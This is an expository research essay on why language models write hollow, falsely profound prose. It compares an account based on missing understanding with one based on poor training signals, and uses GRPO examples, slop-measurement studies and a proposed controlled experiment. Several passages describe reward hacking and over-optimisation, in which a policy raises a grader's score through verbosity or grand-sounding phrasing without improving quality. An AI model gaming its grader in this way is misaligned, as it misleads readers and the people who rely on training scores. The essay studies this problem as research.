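# Rubric-based and expert-graded reinforcement learning as a test of why language models write hollow text

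## Hollow text, its two explanations, and how a grader shapes a model

Text has hollow depth when it seems insightful because it is abstract, grave or polished, but its claims are empty, trivial, wrong or unsupported when examined. Readers often complain of this in the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The popular term "AI slop" is looser and also covers clichés, padding and poor similes.

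There are two competing explanations for why language models write hollow text. The missing-understanding account is that models do not grasp a subject well enough to write about it in depth. The training-signal account is that the people and programs that scored their answers during training could not distinguish depth from the appearance of depth, and so rewarded the appearance.

An invented example shows what the term covers. Suppose someone asks a model why people forget things, and the answer begins:

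> Forgetting is not the failure of memory but the quiet architecture through which the self makes room for its own becoming.

A plain paraphrase of the sentence is "people forget some things, and this leaves them free to change." The first half repeats an assumption in the question. The second half may be true of some people, but the sentence includes no mechanism, example or reason to believe it. And forgetting a door code is plainly a failure of memory. "People lose an old phone number because they stop using it and learn similar ones" is duller, but it is informative and specific enough that it could be wrong. Paraphrase is a fair test for text that offers claims, such as essays, advice and explanations, but a line of verse may fail it without being any worse as verse.

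The idea has a precedent in psychology. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) studied statements that seem impressive and meaningful but are vacuous. They started from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as something designed to impress without direct concern for the truth. One of their examples is "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", a random string of buzzwords in grammatical order. If the same words were scrambled, readers would recognize them as nonsense, because the grammar is what makes a reader assume that somebody meant something.

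In their first study, 280 Canadian undergraduates rated ten such statements from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). Two websites had generated the statements automatically, one using words from the tweets of the author Deepak Chopra. The mean rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and all ten statements averaged above 2. Students who did better on a vocabulary test, or on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, tended to give lower ratings, though the correlations were modest (−0.37 and −0.33). Pennycook and colleagues suggest that some people are more inclined to assume a statement is meaningful, and that some fail to notice when a vague statement needs closer scrutiny.

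Hollow depth in a model's prose includes more than meaningless sentences. A model's sentences usually do mean something, but what they say is trivial or unsupported. The ratings are still relevant to grading, because people in these experiments rated random buzzwords as more profound than mundane truths such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". A grader who scored answers by how profound they seemed would make the same mistake.

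### Who holds which view

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trace weak model prose to the difficulty of rewarding good prose. They note that writing cannot be checked automatically as mathematics and code can. People could label examples of good and bad writing, but this takes expertise, and feedback from uncalibrated people or models may teach a model to exploit the grader's weaknesses. In their example, a language model compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, with its own version and preferred its own, crediting it with emotional depth. Ernaux's passage describes the mirrors, the clientele and the food, while the model's announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". One hand-picked example is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows the kind of error the training-signal account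 depends on, in which a grader mistakes a stated insight for a deeper one. Chakrabarty and colleagues then built a reward model from professional writers' edits.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, make a bolder version of this argument in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They assert that standard reinforcement learning is enough to train even superhuman writing, and that the failure lies in the reward model. Their reasoning starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text of every quality, from novice forum posts to expert prose. The model then tends to match the quality of the text it is given, and nothing in the objective pushes it higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, can push it higher, but only as far as those people can recognise quality, and raters who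 are not experts cannot certify expert writing. If the grader scores slop above good prose, training against it produces more slop. Li and colleagues support this with an experiment on rubrics fitted to expert writing. Their claim that reinforcement learning is enough most needs an experiment, because it assumes that the model can already produce something better for the reward to pick out.

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Bender and Koller (2020). In *Climbing towards NLU*, they define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, a set of pairs $(e, i)$. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. They argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation, however much text it processes, because it is given expressions without the intents.

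Their thought experiment concerns an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns of their messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what rope or coconuts are, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply used to follow messages of a similar form. She may well accept this piece of hollow text, but only because she supplies the meaning herself, with the same generosity that Pennycook and colleagues found in their students. The octopus first faces a request it cannot bluff through when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The bear eats her before she notices the deception.

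Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems that train on form alone. They grant that a learner could pick up part of the meaning from data that contains more than form, such as unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs. Reinforcement learning on code supplies this kind of data, and human ratings carry at least some information about what readers wanted. Their argument therefore doesn't strictly apply to a modern chatbot. Anyone who holds the missing-understanding account today has to make the weaker claim that these additions have not been enough.

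The evidence for the weaker claim is experimental. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) first explains why exams work on people. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of orderly ways, so a short list of questions, called a keystone, can rule out every human misunderstanding. The paper represents an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks every relevant string as valid or invalid, and the correct interpretation as $f^*$. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the whole keystone correctly and yet $f \neq f^*$, which no human could do.

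They used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing an example under constraints and 40% of the time at editing one. The reported failure rate for classifying examples is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly said that it did not rhyme.

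This could produce hollow prose, because a writer that can define irony but cannot use it will fill paragraphs with the right vocabulary and no working instance. This is an extrapolation, since Mancoridis and colleagues did not study essays, and their models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 and others from the same period) are now several generations old. The rhyme example also supports the opposite reading, because GPT-4o was able to reject the line after writing it, and a grader could have turned that rejection into a lower reward. Such self-correction was unreliable, though. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to classify examples it had just written, disagreement ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, again on a scale where 1 is chance.

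An older experiment offers some support for both explanations. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave Pennycook's statements to GPT-4 and several smaller models. GPT-4 rated the pseudo-profound ones 3.70 on average, compared with 2.56 from people. A version of Llama-2 with RLHF rated every kind of statement higher than the version without it, which Herrera-Berg and colleagues take as a hint that feedback training makes models more credulous. They also consider that spotting an empty statement may require a representation of meaning that the models lack. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning did not help. Prompts with one or three rated examples lowered GPT-4's scores for the empty statements to human levels without changing its scores for the other statements, which would be surprising if GPT-4 could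 not tell them apart at all. Still, a model can pick up a style from three examples without understanding it, and rating a sentence is a different task from writing one.

Both explanations can be true of the same model. It might know enough to write well about forgetting but never have been rewarded for using that knowledge, and have nothing worth saying about some other subject.

### How a reward changes a model

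Reinforcement learning further trains a model that can already write, which researchers call the policy. The training program gives the policy a prompt and has it write several answers, which differ because the policy picks each word partly at random. A grader, which may be a person, a reward model or another language model, gives each answer a numerical score. The program then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, and repeats the process with new prompts. At this stage, the policy learns about quality only through the scores.

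Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, is a widely used recipe for turning the numbers into adjustments. An earlier method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model of about the policy's own size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. If a group of $G$ answers receives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

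$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

Take the question about forgetting and a group of four answers (DeepSeekMath used 64). Suppose a first grader gives them 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10. The mean is 5, so the deviations are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Their squares sum to 20, the average square is 5, and the standard deviation is the root of 5, about 2.24. Dividing gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Some programs divide the 20 by three instead of four before taking the root, which shrinks the largest value to 1.16; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.) A second grader scores the same four answers differently:

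| Answer | Grader 1 | Advantage | Grader 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph in the "quiet architecture" style | 8 | +1.34 | 2 | −1.34 |
| Similar reflections with one vague anecdote | 6 | +0.45 | 4 | −0.45 |
| Disuse and interference, explained with an old phone number | 4 | −0.45 | 8 | +1.34 |
| The same facts in a clumsy list | 2 | −1.34 | 6 | +0.45 |

The policy wrote the good explanation in both cases, but the update under grader 1 makes that explanation less likely. This example, which uses invented numbers, illustrates the training-signal account.

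In the basic version of GRPO, every word of an answer receives the same advantage. If a sound explanation ends with an empty sentence and the answer scores well, training makes both more probable. GRPO restrains abrupt changes to the policy with a clipping rule, which limits how much the policy gains from changing a word's probability in any one update, and a penalty (the KL term, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy, usually an earlier version of itself.

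Adding a point to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so it does not matter whether a grader is generous or strict overall. If all four answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a grader that cannot tell a hollow answer from a deep one teaches the model nothing about the difference. But rewards of 7.1, 7, 7 and 7 give the first answer an advantage of 1.73 and the rest −0.58, exactly the same as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Within a group, a tenth of a point for a graver tone can therefore affect training as much as the difference between right and wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general form of this bias, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers hardly vary.

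The comparison also works only on answers that the policy produces. If all four are hollow, either the least hollow or the most impressive still gets a positive advantage, depending on the grader. No grader can directly reinforce an explanation that never appears in the sample. The missing-understanding account is relevant here because a policy without the knowledge would leave even an excellent grader with little to choose from. Training might still produce good explanations gradually, if each round of slightly better answers makes better ones likely in the next.

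### Checked answers and judged answers

For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the reward can come from comparing the model's final answer with a reference answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs (2026)* gives the usual definition, in which the reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Grand or confident phrasing does not raise the reward, because the check covers only the final answer. For the same reason, the prose around a correct answer can still be hollow.

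An essay on forgetting has no reference answer to match, so its reward comes from a person's opinion or a model's imitation of one. This is a proxy reward, a score that training raises in place of the quality people want. A proxy can match quality well on the answers the policy writes at the start of training and badly on later ones, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake.

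Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the quality it stands for falls. Suppose a grader slightly overvalues abstract nouns. Early in training, the policy may improve in several ways at once, and the flaw does little harm. Once those improvements run out, adding more abstraction is the easiest way left to raise the score, and the essays get worse as the score rises. The KL penalty, a standard guard against this, holds the policy near its starting point, which limits good changes as well as bad ones. Reward hacking is any way of raising the proxy reward without improving the intended quality. Li and colleagues name verbosity as a standard case. Many graders score longer answers higher, whether or not the extra words add anything. The term doesn't imply that the policy intends this, since the update rule alone is enough to produce the effect.

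A bad habit that appears during training need not come from the grader. *OR Else* mentions a later variant, Dr. GRPO, whose designers found a bias in the original training objective that can favour ever longer responses. A policy may therefore grow wordy because the grader rewarded length or because of how the update is calculated.

### Why the grader has to change alone

Language models do well at mathematics and code, where training can use a verifiable reward, but write mediocre essays, where it cannot. Chakrabarty and colleagues and Li and colleagues both open with this contrast. It fits the training-signal account, but it is only a correlation, because mathematics and essays differ in much besides the reward. Mathematical problems tend to have one right answer and a notation that carries nearly all of the meaning, whereas an essay on grief or monetary policy depends on the world outside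 the text. Bender and Koller could therefore accept the contrast and say that models do best where form is most nearly sufficient. Failures are also harder to detect in essays, since it may take an expert to recognize a hollow paragraph, while a wrong number is obvious.

To isolate the grader's effect, an experimenter can train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, with the same algorithm, number of answers per prompt and number of updates. One copy receives its rewards from the old grader and the other from the new. Both start with the same knowledge, so a prior lack of understanding cannot explain why one ends up writing less hollow text. Apart from random sampling, whose effect repeated runs can average out, the difference has to come from the rewards.

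It is hard to change the grader while holding everything else fixed. Training with a different grader can change the length of the answers, and length alone can sway the people or models who later compare them. A new grader may also add knowledge. If its criteria for the question about forgetting include disuse and interference, a policy that mentions them by chance will get a higher reward, and over many updates it may acquire facts about memory that it did not reliably have. The text would improve, but a defender of the missing-understanding account could fairly reply that the grader had supplied some of the understanding.

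## Writing down what each explanation predicts before training

An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations only if they predict different results and researchers write those predictions down before training starts. Otherwise, supporters of either explanation can interpret almost any result in their favor.

The experiment compares four copies of the same model. One stays untrained, and the other three get identical training except for the rewards. One of the three gets its rewards from a weak grader, such as a reward model trained on quick comparisons by non-experts. Another gets them from a strong grader, which agrees with experts much more often. The last gets random rewards, because training can change a model's prose even when the rewards carry no information.

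The final scores should come from judges that took no part in training, using held-out prompts and without labels showing which arm wrote each response. The training reward is a poor substitute for these scores. For example, in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write short stories. When a fixed rubric supplied the reward, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version, as judged by GPT-5.2, showed no consistent improvement.

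Outside judges can disagree as well. Motwani and colleagues also trained the model with a rubric that grew during training. On one benchmark, this version won 69.3% of comparisons with the starting model when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but 59.2% when Claude 4.5 Opus was. When Claude instead scored the stories against a rubric, the trained model did slightly worse than the starting model (40.0 against 40.8 out of 100). An experimenter free to choose among these numbers afterwards could report either success or failure, so the plan has to name the judges and the deciding measure.

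### Five predictions

The training-signal account predicts that hollowness falls as the grader improves, so the model trained with the strong grader should write less hollow text than the one trained with the weak grader. If the weak grader gives hollow text higher scores, training may make that model worse than the untrained one. The missing-understanding account predicts that the strong arm will end up close to the others, because its grader has few sound answers to reward. A small fall in hollowness wouldn't refute this account, because a model with a poor grasp of memory still writes some answers that are less hollow than others.

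The accounts also make different predictions about new topics. Suppose the training prompts cover memory and inflation, and the test prompts cover sleep and trade. If the reward was the problem, the policy should learn a general habit, such as explaining a mechanism instead of offering an aphorism, and apply it to any topic on which it has facts to draw on. If poor understanding was the problem, any improvement probably comes from facts about memory and inflation in the grader's criteria, and should mostly disappear on sleep and trade. Both accounts predict failure on topics where the model lacks the relevant facts, so the test topics should be ones on which the untrained model answers plain factual questions well.

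A third prediction concerns what replaces a bad habit. If the strong grader penalises grand aphorisms, a model that knows how forgetting works can explain interference instead, but a model that doesn't may turn to another empty habit, such as a vague anecdote. The policy may also adopt a new empty habit because the grader fails to penalise it. Motwani and colleagues trained several models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Scores on that criterion kept improving, while the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 updates and then declined. To separate the two causes, the experimenter can give the strong grader examples of the new habit. If it scores them highly, the reward is at fault. If it marks them down and the policy still writes that way after long training, the policy probably can't write anything better.

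Follow-up questions test whether a model understands what it wrote. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a work of philosophy, notes that people can quickly assess someone's competence by asking for the principle behind something, posing a counterfactual or setting a hard case. After reading an essay on forgetting, a judge might ask whether people would still forget an old phone number if they never learned another one. The training-signal account predicts that the model can answer such questions both before and after training, while the missing-understanding account predicts that its answers will stay poor even if its essays improve.

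One follow-up question is too few. Mancoridis and colleagues, who found that models often fail to use concepts they can define, also simulated a stricter exam. A model counted as understanding a concept only if it defined it, classified several examples correctly, and then answered ten further questions correctly. The grader should never score the follow-up answers during training, or the policy will learn to pass this test too.

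The last prediction is that if the model already knows enough, it should need little training, because training only has to change which knowledge it uses. Several results suggest that a little training can be enough for this. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. Programs of 151 kilobytes with access to a pretrained model's weights performed strongly on some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

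These results don't provide a cut-off. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that there seems to be no principled way to decide how short a program must be before the change counts as superficial. They also cite critics who found that many tasks need a lot of further training before performance levels off. The shape of the learning curve may be more informative than any single limit. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model absorbs from $n$ training examples:

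$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's prediction error on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average error on new examples. If training only brings out an existing ability, the amount absorbed per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. If training teaches a new ability, the amount may rise at first, because the model has to learn several pieces before any of them is very useful. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for training on example answers and have not extended it to reinforcement learning. They also warn that a model's predictions can improve without the model understanding the material.

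Their toy models also show that a model learns the format of an answer before it learns to get the answer right. Both accounts therefore predict a rapid drop in stock phrases. A policy can stop writing "quiet architecture" and start writing "for example" without learning anything more about forgetting. Supporters of the training-signal account would call this the first effect of a better reward, and their opponents would call it cosmetic, so distinguishing the accounts requires scoring the claims themselves.

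### Recognising hollow text and writing it

Before training, the experimenter can give the model pairs of answers of similar length and tone, one hollow and one sound, and ask which is better. If the model reliably picks the sound answer but still writes hollow ones, it has some knowledge that it doesn't use when writing, which suggests that the training signal is the cause. If it picks at random, it may lack the understanding needed to write sound answers.

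Motwani and colleagues define a generation-verification gap that makes this idea measurable. Let $\bar{G}$ be the average quality of a single answer from the model, and let $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ be the average quality of the answer it picks as the best of $N$ that it wrote itself. The model has a gap if

$$\bar{V}^{(N)} - \bar{G} > 0$$

for some $N$. To measure it, they had the model write $N$ stories for a prompt, compare every pair and choose the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, which stood in for the true measure of quality, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, even at $N = 2$. The advantage grew with $N$ and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

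For two answers, they prove that the gap is a product, $\mu\nu$. The first factor, $\mu$, is the average difference in quality between two of the model's answers. The second, $\nu$, is how much better than chance the model ranks such pairs, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two answers differ by 0.2 on average and the model picks the better one 75% of the time regardless of the difference, the gap is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. The gap is zero if all the answers are equally hollow ($\mu = 0$) or if the model can't rank them ($\nu = 0$), and it is negative if the model prefers the hollow ones. The experimenter should report both factors, since a model that ranks other people's answers well but writes only hollow ones has a different problem from a model that can't rank at all.

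Motwani and colleagues then trained the model on its own judgement. A frozen copy of the starting model compared pairs of the policy's stories against a list of criteria, which grew by one every 100 updates until there were 13. For an idealised update of small size $\eta$, they prove that average quality rises by about $\eta/2$ times the gap. In practice, three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the starting model could judge fiction better than it could write it, because no stronger model supplied the rewards. But the researchers supplied the criteria, which include avoiding "moralizing conclusions", and readers can prefer a story for reasons unrelated to hollowness.

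Recognition is weaker evidence when someone else wrote the answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares it to picking a name from a list, which is easier than remembering the name, and notes that models can prefer a stronger model's output without being able to match it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward model built from a language model's own probabilities can verify correct answers accurately even if the language model cannot generate them. One of its test problems is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. A model might likewise recognize a good essay without being able to write one. The gap avoids this problem because the model chooses among its own answers, so a positive gap means it sometimes writes better ones and can tell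 which they are.

Failure to recognise hollow text is also ambiguous, because the model may be able to tell but be credulous by default, as GPT-4 was until Herrera-Berg and colleagues gave it a few rated examples. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with rated examples before concluding that the model can't tell. The experimenter should also have the model judge finished answers rather than write a rubric. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) treats writing a specification as a form of generation, so a model that writes a poor rubric may still be a decent judge.

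Some models have shown the opposite gap. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found that models, including GPT-4, regularly outperformed people at producing text and images but did worse at telling good candidates from bad ones and at answering questions about the content. If a current model did the same with essays, that would support the missing-understanding account.

### Two escapes

If the strong grader makes no difference, a supporter of the training-signal account can reply that the grader was not yet good enough. No grader is perfect, so supporters can always make this reply unless both sides agree beforehand on how good the grader must be.

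They can do this by settling on a measure of grader quality. Experts rank pairs of the untrained model's answers, and the experimenter records how often each grader agrees with them, giving more weight to pairs that differ more. Supporters then commit to a definite prediction, for example that if the strong grader agrees with the experts on at least 80% of pairs and the weak grader on at most 60%, the strong arm will produce at least 15 fewer hollow answers per hundred than the weak arm. If the graders meet these conditions but the difference is smaller than predicted, the prediction has failed.

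A grader that starts at 80% may not stay there as the policy's answers change, so the experts should rank new pairs at set points during training. If the strong grader drops below 80%, the run is inconclusive between the two accounts. The claim that a grader at 95% would have succeeded is a new prediction that needs its own experiment, and it becomes harder to believe if better and better graders keep failing.

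If hollowness falls instead, supporters of the missing-understanding account can still reply that training taught the model to understand. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers a way to examine this reply. It distinguishes elicitation, in which training increases how often the model produces a behaviour it was already capable of, from creation, in which training makes the model capable of a new behaviour. Improvement alone doesn't show which of these happened.

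Their argument uses a standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $R(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained policy $q$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(y_a)}{q(y_b)} = \log\frac{p_0(y_a)}{p_0(y_b)} + \frac{R(y_a)-R(y_b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the untrained model explains forgetting properly in 1% of its answers and writes something hollow in the other 99%. The first term on the right is then about −4.6. If sound answers earn one point more and $\beta$ is 0.2, the second term is 5. The total is 0.4, so training raises the share of sound answers from 1% to about 60%. The untrained model could already write all of those answers, though. If $p_0$ were zero for every sound answer, no reward could make the model produce them.

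Li and Liu conclude that the key evidence for elicitation is whether the untrained model produces the behaviour when it gets many more attempts. If 1% of its answers contain a sound explanation, 300 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one. The plan has to fix the number of attempts, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. Experts also need to read the answers that the judges select, because a judge that wrongly passes 2% of hollow answers would pass about six in 300, when only about three are sound.

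The follow-up questions also limit when this reply can hold. If the model already answered them well before training, training can't have taught it that understanding. The reply may be right if the model answered them badly before training and well afterwards.

There is also a rough limit on how much a model can learn from rewards. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which summarises Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, gives a rule of thumb of about one bit of information per episode, which here means one scored answer. Motwani and colleagues used 200 prompts, 8 answers per prompt and 1,300 updates. Assuming a generous eight prompts per update, that is 83,200 answers and about 10 kilobytes of information, or about 50 bytes per prompt. If that rule holds, this could be enough for a model to learn which of its existing explanations to use, but it leaves little room for learning new ones.

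A more direct test would be to teach the facts first. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught models a skill such as multiplication, a later task that relied on it took roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn. The experimenter could train one copy of the model on textbook material about memory and then train it with the strong grader. If this copy improved far faster than a copy trained with the grader alone, the original model probably lacked some of the understanding.

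### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the strong grader agrees with experts on 80% of pairs and the weak grader on 60%, and neither rate changes. Each arm writes 200 answers on new topics. The table gives three hypothetical results.

| Result | Measure | Untrained | Random reward | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stock phrases per 1,000 words | 12 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
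| A | Hollow answers per 100 | 60 | 59 | 57 | 31 |
| A | Follow-up questions right (%) | 81 | 80 | 81 | 83 |
| B | Stock phrases per 1,000 words | 12 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| B | Hollow answers per 100 | 60 | 61 | 59 | 57 |
| B | Follow-up questions right (%) | 38 | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| C | Stock phrases per 1,000 words | 12 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | Hollow answers per 100 | 60 | 42 | 41 | 40 |
| C | Follow-up questions right (%) | 65 | 66 | 64 | 66 |

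Result A favours the training-signal account. The strong arm writes 26 fewer hollow answers per hundred than the weak arm, well over the predicted 15. With 200 answers per arm, the standard error of this difference is about 5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which answers were chosen. The untrained model also answered most follow-up questions correctly, so it is hard to argue that training taught it the subject. The case would be stronger if the untrained model had also picked the sound answer in, say, 84% of pairs.

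In result B, stock phrases fall just as far, but the strong arm's answers are about as hollow as the weak arm's. The difference between them is two per hundred, which is well within chance. The follow-up answers remain poor. This result favours the missing-understanding account, especially if the untrained model picked the sound answer only 54% of the time.

Result C favours neither account. Hollowness falls by about a third, but random rewards work nearly as well as the strong grader, so the grader's judgement can't be the main cause. This could plausibly happen, since random rewards have raised some models' scores in mathematics. A model can't learn anything about sleep or trade from random rewards, so the result might count against the missing-understanding account, but only if the experimenter can rule out simpler causes, such as shorter answers with less room for empty claims.

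A real experiment could produce result A on some subjects and result B on others, since a model may understand inflation better than grief. An average over all subjects would hide this. The plan should divide the subjects into two groups by how well the untrained model answers follow-up questions, and the experimenter should report each group's results separately.

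## Measuring hollowness independently of the grader

The count of hollow answers can't come from the training grader or from any judge that shares its preferences. Researchers have instead tried professional editors, word statistics, language models, models' internal representations and panels of subject experts.

### What professional editors mark

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tried to make the loose term "slop" measurable. They asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define it, and sorted the definitions into seven codes under three themes.

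| Theme | Code | Problems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words for little information; statements that would fit almost any context |
| Information utility | Relevance | Content that does not address the question |
| Information quality | Factuality | Wrong, invented or misleading claims |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one |
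| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
| Style quality | Coherence | Sentences or paragraphs that do not follow from one another |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy, needlessly complex or unsuitable language |

Three copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years of experience, then read news articles by people and by models, and models' short answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the bad passages and assigned codes to them.

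The editors mostly agreed about where the problems were. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. But they didn't agree about which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 across the three pairs of editors. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa can look poor when a label is uncommon. Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive to this, but it was still low, at 0.07 to 0.21.

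Agreement on the individual codes was better. On the second coefficient, factuality reached 0.75, bias 0.73, density 0.55 and coherence 0.51, while relevance, tone and structure stayed below 0.25. Some of this agreement was that a problem was absent. Kappa for density was only 0.17. One editor highlighted about ten passages per text, while the other two highlighted five and three.

The taxonomy has no code for a claim that sounds deeper than it is; density and factuality come closest. All three editors highlighted a passage that calls the word "witch" "not merely a word but an archetype", and the study files it under tone, which also covers stiff phrasing and jargon. A total slop score could also fall because a policy stopped repeating itself, even if its claims stayed just as empty. The problems associated with a verdict of slop varied by type of text. In news they were mainly weak relevance,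 density, tone and coherence, and in short answers they were factual errors and poor structure.

### Automatic scores and model judges

Shaib and colleagues next looked for an automatic substitute for the editors. They fitted linear models to features such as word frequency, repetition and sentence structure. Given one slop text and one other text, the best model ranked the slop text as worse 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on professional writers' edits did little better. Its scores correlated with the slop verdicts at only 0.25 on news and 0.15 on short answers.

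Language models did badly too, even with the editors' guide in the prompt. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about 34% for the editors, and GPT-5 caught only 12% of the texts that the editors had labelled. The models' kappa with the editors was about zero, but this alone is weak evidence against them, because the editors' kappa with one another was also about zero.

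When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it highlighted something in 80% of articles, and the editors did so in 82%. GPT-5's choice of articles matched the editors' with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83, about what a program would score by picking 80% of the articles at random. Within the articles, GPT-5's highlights covered on average only 3% of the text that the editors had highlighted for the same code.

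GPT-4 showed similar leniency in a 2023 experiment by Herrera-Berg and colleagues. It overrated mundane and motivational statements by about as much as pseudo-profound ones, and it ranked the three kinds in the same order as people did. Such a judge's absolute scores are misleading, but its comparisons between two texts may still be useful. Several smaller models did worse because they overrated the pseudo-profound statements most. One model, Tk-Instruct, avoided this error only by rating everything low, including the motivational statements that people found profound.

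A legal exam shows more precisely where a lenient LLM judge goes wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write a judgment for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The official examiners graded the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis.

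| Writer | Examiners: style (of 10) | GPT-4o: style | Examiners: substance (of 90) | GPT-4o: substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7 | 8 | 23 | 82 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 77 |

The examiners and GPT-4o nearly agree about the language, except for Bielik's style, and disagree about everything else. On the use of legal provisions, the examiners gave all three judgments 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. This is an almost pure example of hollow depth, since the judgments read like legal reasoning but lacked the law to support it. However, the sample is only three texts about one case, and GPT-4o is an old model.

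Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *LitReview Arena*, using reviews of scientific literature. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. Each expert saw two anonymous drafts side by side, in random order, and compared them on coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. The expert could choose either draft, a tie or "both bad" on each criterion.

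About 3,000 such judgments gave Elo ratings, a system from chess, for human drafts and nine AI systems. On the usual Elo scale, a draft with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

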